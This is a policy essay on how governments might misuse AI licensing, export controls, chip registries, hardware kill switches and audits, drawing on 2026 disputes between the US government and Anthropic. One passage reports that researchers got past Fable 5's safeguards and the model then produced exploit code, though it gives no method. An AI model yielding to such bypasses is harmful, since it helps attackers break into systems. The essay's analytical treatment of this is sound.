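Patel expects governments to exploit the vagueness of terms such as "catastrophic risk". In his examples, officials ban a model as manipulative because it tells users the administration's tariff policy is misguided, and call another a threat to national security because it refuses to help with mass surveillance. They might also treat any model trained to refuse unlawful orders as an "autonomy risk".

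The 2023 proposal gives the tariff example some support because its list of dangerous abilities includes highly persuasive disinformation. Anthropic's four risks do not include persuasion, so they would give the same officials no grounds to act. The model that refuses orders is a harder case because loss of control is one of the four risks. But under the framework, the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluator would have to find a significant risk of catastrophic harm, meaning serious loss of life, injury or damage. A refusal to help with surveillance would be unlikely to meet that standard.

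The agency's discretion then shifts to the choice of evaluator. The framework allows an agency to review an evaluator's qualifications case by case, without a fixed standard, so a government that wanted to stop a release could disqualify the evaluator who found the model safe. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, mainly to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Random assignment would also make it harder for the government to pick a compliant evaluator, though the agency would still rate them.

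Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in a March 2026 recording that critics of AI regulation treat government involvement as a matter of more or less, when its terms matter most (Wiblin 2026). He compares it to a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety. Someone who supports that law can still object if the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to pass. This is a good reply to the charge of hypocrisy, which was Wiblin's target. It answers Patel only if drafters can write terms that hold, and Patel admits he does not know how to design such a system.

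Gregory adds that the meaning of "safety" can itself shift, a problem that careful drafting may not solve. He sees it moving in government contracts and policy documents from protecting the public towards making systems controllable by the state. His main example is an executive order of July 2025 against "woke" AI, which left companies' legal freedom unchanged but made ethical safeguards a political liability. His evidence comes almost entirely from one administration, so it supports a warning better than a general rule about authoritarian governments.

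### Whether a later government would misuse it

Over several decades, some official will almost certainly try to misuse any licensing power. Patel points out that other powers have already been misused under governments not considered autocratic. The 2001 Patriot Act let the National Security Agency collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the agency used that word to justify collecting nearly every American's phone records. A secret court approved the programme for years. After Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, Congress took two years to end the bulk collection.

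That history only partly supports the premise. A vague word and a friendly court were enough to sustain the abuse, but a leak, a free press and a working legislature eventually ended it. The danger is much greater where those checks are gone, and some democracies will probably start to lose them while a licensing law is in force.

Patel's argument against licensing AI models would also rule out licences for drugs and airlines, which most people accept. Patel would answer that governments will be more tempted to control AI, because people will increasingly get their news, advice and commercial services through it. If that is right, the closest comparison is a broadcasting licence, and broadcasting licences have a worse history than drug or airline licences.

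Wiblin also warns against sliding from predicting that powerful people will abuse their position to accepting that abuse. He suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits on military AI because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor. For the same reason, legislators could write limits into a licensing statute while they still can.

### Licensing without a licensing law: June 2026

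On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by crediting the administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. Under the voluntary review, the government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

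Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Late on Friday 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

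The letter relied on two existing powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because it might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

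According to Mayer Brown, this use of the law was new in several ways. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its code or its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The department had also never used a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. Still, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of diversion some factual basis.

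The government did not publish the letter, so the public learned of it from Anthropic and then from leaked copies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that companies call such documents "is-informed" letters and that Commerce has often used them to restrict chip sales to China without a public notice. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a general fear of such diversion. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted account of the copy Bloomberg saw, adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The accounts are compatible if the letter named a type of danger but gave no evidence that these models posed it. Anthropic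 also complained that it had received no specific details.

In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department which laws it was relying on and how it had evaluated the models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, while a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

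On 26 June, Lutnick let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, he withdrew the controls, and Fable returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work beside its testers, computing power for its research and prompt warnings about attempts to bypass safeguards.

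Much of this resembled the voluntary scheme of 2 June, but Anthropic agreed to it while the government was blocking its newest products. The practice also spread to another developer, which said on 26 June that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were.

### A security measure or pressure on a critic

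The government had a plausible reason to act. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. If the government believed a public model could help foreign spies break into computers, it had reason to act before finishing its analysis. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney's comparison of the two positions, calls the government's case persuasive. The known conditions of release concerned testing and safeguards, which also suggests a security motive. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the controls ended soon afterwards.

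Others saw the letter as further pressure on a company that had already defied the administration, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. If so, the order removed almost no capability from the world. It is also unclear why a flaw in Fable's safeguards called for barring Anthropic's foreign employees from Mythos, or why no other company received a similar letter. Just Security pointed out that the department could end speculation about its motives by publishing its concerns and what a company must do to address them.

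The government may have acted out of both security concerns and revenge. The evidence probably fits a real security concern better than revenge alone, because a government intent on punishment had little reason to stop after 18 days. But it is still unexplained why the government issued such a broad order against this particular company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

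### The supply-chain designation

The suspicion of revenge came from a quarrel earlier in the year. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for letting AI alone decide to kill. The administration demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and the company refused. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Wiblin says the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The label restricts military agencies and defence contractors from using Anthropic's products. In June, Hegseth rejected the company's petition to change the label (Fortune, 2026).

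Patel and Wiblin accept that the Pentagon could reasonably have ended its contract with Anthropic, since an army may not want a supplier that can veto its operations, but they object to the punishment. Patel traces the power to punish the company to a 2018 defence law meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of American military equipment, and he says the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. Wiblin adds that the government soon accepted from OpenAI the same terms for ending a contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

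Courts have reached conflicting conclusions about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority's reasoning could apply to many other developers, because any developer that can update its safeguards can influence its models.

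### Whether a licence would add a new power

These cases badly weaken the premise that licensing would give the government a power it otherwise lacks. The June letter stopped a release at once, without a hearing and under threat of criminal penalties, which is more than most licensing proposals would allow. Patel's own examples of abuse involve statutes unrelated to AI. Gregory describes a method that needs no statute. Each company has a reason to give up its ethical limits because it could otherwise lose government contracts to a rival that drops them. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

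A dedicated licensing statute would still extend the government's power over AI models. Export law covers foreigners, and it reached American users only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. The export letter was a single event, but a licence requirement would apply to every new model and so give the government regular opportunities for pressure. The customer who sued in June could also argue that Congress had never given the department this authority, and a clear licensing law would end that argument.

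Whether a licensing statute increases the government's power therefore depends on what it does to the older laws. If Congress adds a licensing agency and leaves export letters as they are, officials can choose whichever route has fewer safeguards. Congress could instead make the new process the only way to block a commercial model on safety grounds, with an exception for exports to named foreign intelligence services. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company's framework would create a statutory process but would still let officials use export letters.

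### Which safeguards would have mattered

Written criteria would probably have helped most in June, because nobody had agreed how serious a method of bypassing safeguards must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such methods on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would have scored low on added ability. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds under an existing export category, so that every developer would at least know in advance what the government fears.

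If the government had been required to give its reasons, Anthropic could have answered the evidence on the first day. The company says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. Some evidence in such cases will be secret, but the government could show it to company staff with security clearance or to a judge.

A deadline might have changed nothing, depending on its length. If the emergency measures in Anthropic's framework lapsed after 30 days without a court's approval, the June order would have ended before reaching that limit. A shorter limit would put more pressure on officials to prepare a case, but it would also favour a company that could wait for the measures to lapse.

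Court review was available in principle, and a customer was the one that used it. A developer in Anthropic's position has a strong reason not to sue, because it needs the same officials' goodwill for its next release. Courts can also be slow. In the dispute over the supply-chain label, the appeal ruling came about seven months after Hegseth's decision. Giving customers and researchers a clear right to sue would therefore be more useful than giving developers another right.

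All four safeguards can fail together, as they did for the Budapest radio station Klubrádió. Its licence ran for seven years and expired in February 2021. The media law listed grounds for refusing renewal, and the Media Council's stated reason was that the station had filed reports on its programme quotas late. A Budapest court upheld the decision, and the station lost its frequency and continued online. The European Commission considered the refusal disproportionate and discriminatory and took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice, but the case could not put the station back on the air in time.

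The Hungarian council used precise criteria as its excuse, and Anthropic's list of violations could be abused in a similar way. The first violation listed is failing to complete and publish the required documents, and the remedies include a ban on releasing further models. The ban would end when the developer corrected the failure, so it is less severe than losing a frequency, but a hostile agency could keep finding new gaps in the paperwork. Drafters could limit the penalty for late or incomplete documents to a fine and require the agency to publish how it treated the same failure by other developers. Publishing this would expose selective enforcement even where courts are unlikely to punish it.

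### Safety gained and harm done

To compare the benefits and harms of licensing, let *b* be the yearly chance that it prevents a catastrophe and *L* the loss that the catastrophe would cause. Let *a* be the yearly chance of serious political abuse that would not have happened without the licence, and *H* the harm it would do. Leaving aside ordinary costs such as delayed products, licensing is worthwhile if

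*b* · *L* > *a* · *H*.

The quantity *a* includes only the risk of abuse that licensing adds. If officials would abuse existing laws in 3% of years anyway and a licensing statute raised this to 4%, *a* would be 1 percentage point. If the statute closed off the older routes to abuse, *a* could be negative. No one has measured any of these quantities, so the fourth premise of the abuse argument is a guess about their relative size.

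Patel thinks licensing would add little safety because the technology will spread. He expects many developers to match today's best models within about 12 months, so licensing the leading companies would help for months at most. He prefers bans on specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and laws that restrict the government's own use of AI. These laws are the strongest alternative to licensing because they would still be useful if the wrong people controlled the licensing office.

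Bans on use punish people after the fact, so they do little against unidentifiable attackers or irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Amodei argues that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Even a few months' delay can matter if defenders use the time, which was the purpose of giving Mythos to selected organisations first. The June letter worked against this by cutting off those defenders too, and Axios reported that the loss also weakened American allies' cyber capabilities.

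Licensing could therefore be worth its political risk for a small number of models with a demonstrated ability to help cause mass death. It is much harder to justify for models whose worst known misuse is already possible with existing tools.

### Licensing under the four disruptions

A licensing statute should survive an ordinary change of government better than Biden's reporting order did, because repeal needs an act of Congress. A new government could still approve every application without reading it. Cutting the agency's budget would be riskier under a true licence, because applications would pile up and some of the richest companies in the country would complain to Congress, which might restore the staff or repeal the law. Under Anthropic's design, the same cuts would cause no delay, so they would attract little notice. Under OpenAI's federal framework, the evaluator cannot block a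 release, so a hostile successor would have even less power to misuse, but there would also be less to enforce.

A licensing office is as vulnerable to industry capture as any other AI regulator, and strict licensing could concentrate development in the companies that hold licences. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare small developers the cost of compliance, which weakens the complaint that large companies support licensing to shut out rivals. The thresholds would also leave a dangerous model from a small developer outside the rules.

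After a regime change, licensing adds little to the power of rulers who can seize data centres anyway. The licensing agency's records are a greater concern. They would include information about unreleased models, and under Anthropic's framework the agency could demand detailed documents on each company's security. Strict limits on how long the agency keeps this information would reduce what new rulers could inherit.

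Licensing is most dangerous during democratic backsliding, when a leader still wants legal cover and can still get it. There are few companies to target, each new model is another chance to pressure them, and most voters cannot judge a technical reason for refusing a licence. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president could also dismiss the head of the licensing office. A broad licensing requirement like the one proposed in 2023 would give that president a stronger legal basis for what the administration did in June 2026. The government would probably have less arbitrary power than it has now if it could block models only for listed risks and with a court's approval, and if this power replaced the export route for commercial releases.

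## Control of AI chips and computing power

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. It had previously applied that law to AI mainly by controlling chip sales. Chip controls take effect earlier than model licences, because a developer cannot train a frontier model without enough computing power. They also affect more kinds of work, since the same chips run climate simulations, drug research and financial models.

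### Why computing power is a point of control

Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models because officials can count them and very few companies can make the best ones. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, and TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the most advanced production. Sastry and colleagues compare this concentration with nuclear technology, where 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that supplier countries control. They think a secret factory for advanced chips would be very hard to build.

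The same concentration would help a government that wanted to abuse its control. It could ration much of the world's AI computing power by giving orders to a handful of companies, most of which need its licences or its business.

Control of chips will probably weaken over time. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. China is also investing heavily in its own chip industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that these trends could erode the leverage of today's chip-making countries by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

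### From export controls to switches inside the chip

An export control forbids companies to sell certain goods abroad without a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls. It is part of the Commerce Department, so the president can direct it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency decisions. A company that objects to a decision therefore usually has to persuade Congress or make a deal with the administration. Foreign buyers have even less protection, because they cannot vote in American elections.

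A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal. The agency that kept it would know which companies and universities had computing power and how much, though it could not disable their chips. A hostile government could use the registry to choose targets for tax inspections or seizures. Courts could punish such misuse if someone discovered it, but the targets would not see that officials had searched the registry. A registry would therefore need a log of every search and an outside body to review the log.

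Customer checks require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify their large customers and find out what they intend to do. They already record most of the useful information for billing. In tests, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a job among several companies. In one analysis, the training run for the BLOOM model, which used about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could theoretically pass as 58 runs of 10^22. Sastry and colleagues do not want cloud companies to decide alone who gets access, because the companies profit from granting it. If officials decide instead, a customer who loses access can sue or move to another provider, but neither remedy helps much if every provider wants the government's favour, as in the Halden case.

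Location checks show where a chip is but not what it does. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. If a chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur were in Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, a server in Kuala Lumpur would not receive the answer for at least 25 milliseconds. Delaying the answer only makes a chip seem further away, and it can seem nearer than it is only if someone copies its secret key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Whoever runs the servers can misuse the results only if a penalty depends on them, such as a refusal to sell the owner more chips.

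Limits on use can be built into the chip itself. One design puts thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip, and each block disables part of the chip unless it regularly receives a new coded licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100. Another design would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences controls the chips. If the key holder stopped signing, a court could order it to resume, but the chip owner's work would already have stopped. No manufacturer has a working version that can withstand a determined attacker.

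### What researchers have said about abuse by governments

Sastry and colleagues raised this danger in 2024. Before any government set up a chip registry, they wanted to know how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" might misuse the information. They also warned that compute governance could "entrench authoritarian regimes", and that a single international AI project could, in the worst case, give an illegitimate government a monopoly on the technology. They thought remote switches might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. They recommended judicial review and inspectors general, as well as excluding consumer hardware and controlling computing power only where punishment after the fact would come too late. All of these safeguards work only while the government respects its own rules.

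The 2026 taxonomy in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the technical readiness of 20 mechanisms. It only briefly discusses capture by large AI companies, suppression of academic research and abuse by authoritarian governments. Its detailed analysis of attackers covers three levels, companies, well-resourced groups and states, all trying to evade the controls, but does not include the government that holds the keys. Its main proposed protection against that government is to require approval from a majority of several governments, but nobody has produced a detailed design for this. Researchers have therefore clearly identified the problem but have done much less engineering work on it than on smuggling.

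### How American chip controls have changed

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen allies would have kept nearly free access, countries under American arms embargoes would have had almost none, and the rest would have faced limits on quantity. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The reversal was an ordinary result of a change of administration, although there was also lobbying against the rule. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had publicly attacked it when it came out.

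Later reversals happened within a single presidency. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to fit the existing limits, and sales to China stopped. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration promised to grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20%. In December he agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

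A government can have honest security reasons for allowing such sales, and officials argued that Chinese developers who buy American chips stay dependent on American technology. That argument does not explain the payment, because giving the Treasury a share does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell. The 2018 Act also forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration gave the payment a firmer legal basis by imposing a 25% import tariff on such chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China. The 15% arrangement looks like repurposing, and it drew no serious challenge in court because the companies with the best grounds to sue were getting their sales back.

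Congress has since tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. Nvidia, with White House support, helped to remove one such measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the 2025 defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Senator Jim Banks, a Republican sponsor of the act, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three new chip measures to the next defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump on the issue in September. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first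 time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the three measures needed to be added to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The measures were still not law on 4 December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act covers chip-making machines. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad, so the United States may soon have its first chip-location law.

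*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department could choose from several kinds of security mechanism, including periodic inspections, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that inspections have to be random or at very short notice to be effective, since owners could otherwise move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. A reluctant administration could therefore comply by choosing a weak mechanism and waiting until the deadline to require it.

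The technical objections to location checks have weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). On 30 November, days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced tighter safeguards (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026)). It will require smaller cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for American government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia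 can introduce its own policy sooner than Congress can pass a law, but it can also withdraw that policy if Congress loses interest.

The ban on selling China the most advanced chips has survived a change of party in the White House and heavy lobbying. The limits on less advanced chips have changed several times in two years, mostly because Trump changed his mind. A statute would make the ban harder to change, but if it lasted exactly 18 months, it would expire around the middle of 2028, while Trump is still president.

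### The argument that strict control could make authoritarian rule permanent

Some critics of compute governance accept that advanced AI may be catastrophically dangerous but still oppose strict control of chips. One, an expert on AI workloads who advised the federal government on chip export controls, disputes the common claim that humanity can choose between a large risk of catastrophe and a harmless delay. This critic argues that whether the delay is harmless depends on how governments bring it about. Strict control of the world's chips would require severe enforcement over a very important resource and give whoever ran it enormous power. If a country adopted such a system while its democracy was backsliding, its leaders would be more likely to use it to stay in power permanently. The resulting future could contain so much suffering and so little freedom that it would be worse than human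 extinction.

The weakest step is the claim that such a regime would be permanent, since most dictatorships eventually fall. A related argument, which compares an AI economy to an oil state, gives a reason it might last. Most rulers need their people to work, so violent repression reduces the wealth that pays for it. An oil state keeps its income whatever happens to the population, and the same might be true where AI does most of the work. Norway complicates the comparison, because it was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If the analogy holds, the danger depends heavily on how strong a country's institutions are when it gains control of the resource.

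Supporters of strict control often reply that governments already control uranium without becoming tyrannies. Critics answer that uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so a government has to look at what users do with them to know whether anyone is using them dangerously. Sastry and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that enriched uranium has a narrower range of likely uses than a capable AI model. They add that chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive.

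This argument is strongest against proposals such as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips outside a monitored site. It is much weaker against today's rules, and the critic accepts some export controls and customer checks. A government can seize data centres without such controls, so, as with licensing, only the extra power the controls would give it counts against them.

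### Narrow thresholds, limited monitoring and expiry dates

One reply is to control only the largest users. A rule that starts at 10^26 operations affects a few rich companies and no university. But if better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10^26 today would need about 10^23 after ten years. That is close to the number used to train AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure model that scientists use for ordinary research. The regulator would have to let dangerous models fall below the threshold or lower it until it covered many harmless users. A government seeking more power could justify the lower threshold on safety grounds.

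Another approach is to limit what officials can see. A customer check can use the number and type of chips a customer rents and how they are connected, without looking at the customer's data. A location check needs even less information. The compliance-only hardware that Sastry and colleagues hope for would limit officials' view the most, but the critic spent months looking for a way to identify only the dangerous uses and concluded that there was probably none. The evidence so far supports the critic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the secure areas on current AI chips cannot yet verify work spread across many chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of them.

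An expiry date forces a government to win a new vote to keep its powers. This is useful after an ordinary election, when the new majority may disagree with the old one. It is a weaker safeguard where a ruling party controls the legislature, and even healthy legislatures tend to renew security powers. Congress extended the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions several times before letting some lapse in 2020.

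### Shared keys

Engineers could also divide control of a chip among several holders, so that no single government can use it alone. Each holder would sign requests with a secret digital key. The chip would store the matching public keys, which can verify signatures but not create them, and would act only on requests with enough valid signatures. Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. However, those locks mainly prevent unauthorised use by subordinates. They do little to restrain a head of government, since an American president can still order a launch alone.

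Suppose that any three of five keyholders can approve a large training run: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a government testing laboratory, a private auditor and a foreign partner. If each had a 20% chance of falling under the control of someone who would abuse its key, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least three would be captured in this way would be about 6%, much lower than the 20% for a single keyholder.

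But the three American public bodies are not independent of each other. A president who controls their heads has all three signatures, and the auditor and the foreign partner can then only watch. The risk returns to roughly 20%, the chance of one bad president. That president could approve a favoured company's run and stop a rival's by withholding the signatures.

Raising the number of signatures from three to four would not solve this. In general, let *n* be the number of holders, *k* the number of signatures needed and *m* the number of holders that one government controls. The government can approve a run alone if *m* ≥ *k*, and it can block one alone if *n* − *m* < *k*. To prevent both, the designers need

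*m* < *k* ≤ *n* − *m*,

which is possible only if *m* is less than half of *n*. A government with three of five keys can always do at least one of these things. If the rule requires four signatures, it can no longer approve runs alone, but it can still block every rival. If the rule requires two, it can no longer block a run that both of the other holders approve, but it can still approve any run alone. The choice of who holds the keys therefore matters more than the number of signatures.

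Designers also have to decide what happens when key holders do not respond. If chips need regular permission to run, three empty posts are enough to shut them down, much as unfilled seats on Mexico's information regulator stopped its work. If chips run until three holders order them to stop, empty posts leave them running. The second arrangement protects better against a hostile government but less well against a reckless developer. Key holders acting in good faith might also block useful work, because each has something like a veto and little to gain from approving it. To decide well, they also need detailed information about each run, some of which will be commercially secret.

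### Rules enforced by officials and rules built into chips

One announcement ended the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply, which shows how quickly a rule that depends on officials can disappear. A limit built into the chips would have remained in every one already sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them. A limit that a government orders in 2027 would therefore become widespread between about 2032 and 2035, under a different president and possibly after manufacturing has spread to other countries.

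A new government that holds the key used to sign chip licences can end a licensing limit by signing a permanent licence for every chip, so the limit constrains chip owners much more than it constrains the government. Only a limit without a key, such as a fixed cap on how fast chips can exchange data, would be hard for a new government to repeal.

The same fixed cap would be hard to correct. If better training methods made it useless, or if it slowed medical research, the hardware would have to be replaced. The design with thousands of security blocks has a similar problem, because it stores the public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. If a government seizes the secret keys, the owners cannot switch their chips to keys held by someone more trustworthy. Designers could make the keys replaceable by a software update, but then whoever controls the updates would also control the chips.

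A chip carries out any order with a valid signature, lawful or not, whereas an official can notice an absurd result, ask for advice, resign or talk to a reporter. Hardware limits therefore suit simple rules that are unlikely to need exceptions, and are a poor way to enforce a judgement about which developer is dangerous.

### Chip controls under the four disruptions

| Measure | Ordinary turnover | Democratic backsliding | Regime change | Capture |
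|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Change quickly unless Congress fixes them | Useful for rewarding friends and punishing critics | New rulers inherit control over foreign buyers | Chipmakers win exceptions |
| Chip registry | Likely to survive, but may lose staff | Reveals whom to target | The list passes to the new rulers | Owners win exemptions |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies keep their billing data anyway | Officials can put private pressure on cloud companies | Little added power over domestic companies | Large providers gain from costly rules |
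| Location checks | Survive if a statute requires them | Little to abuse unless penalties follow | Show roughly where chips are | Agencies choose the weakest method |
| Hardware limits | Remain in chips, but key holders can waive them | The key holder can shut down opponents | New rulers may get a remote switch | Key holders favour established companies |

Ordinary political turnover mainly threatens export controls, because so much of their content is administrative policy. The three measures in the defence bill would make the controls less vulnerable. Industry capture has also weakened them, and Nvidia's success against the GAIN AI Act shows that the industry can influence Congress as well as the Commerce Department.

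Location checks are the least risky of these controls under democratic backsliding, because they collect little information and don't block anyone's use of chips by themselves. A registry is riskier but tolerable if it covers only large data centres and deletes old records. Customer checks need a rule requiring cloud companies to tell customers why they lost access, so that a court can review the reasons. Hardware switches are the riskiest, and sharing the keys among agencies that answer to one president barely reduces the risk.

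Regime change in a chip-exporting state would also affect countries whose own institutions are intact. If only American officials could switch the chips off remotely, a hospital in Brazil or a university in France could lose its computing power because of a political crisis in Washington, without any vote or court case in its own country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Governments that buy chips have good reason to reject a switch that a foreign president could use, even if they trust the current president.

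## Independent audits and public disclosure

Audits and disclosure rules produce information about AI developers but, unlike licences or chip controls, do not let officials stop them. This gives a hostile government less to misuse, but the information does little good unless someone with power is willing to act on it.

### Three kinds of check

People use the word "audit" for three arrangements. In a government test, officials examine a model, as the American testing centre did with DeepSeek's. In a private audit, a developer hires an outside firm to examine its model. In public disclosure, the developer publishes its safety plans and results for anyone to check.

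| | Government test | Private audit | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The government | Usually the developer | Nobody |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Usually the developer | The developer pays to publish, and readers pay to check |
| Who sees the result | Officials, who may publish it | The developer, then whoever the law names | Everyone, apart from redacted passages |
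| Who can act on it | Officials with power over the developer | Regulators and courts, if the law gives them a role | Customers, investors, journalists, voters and courts |

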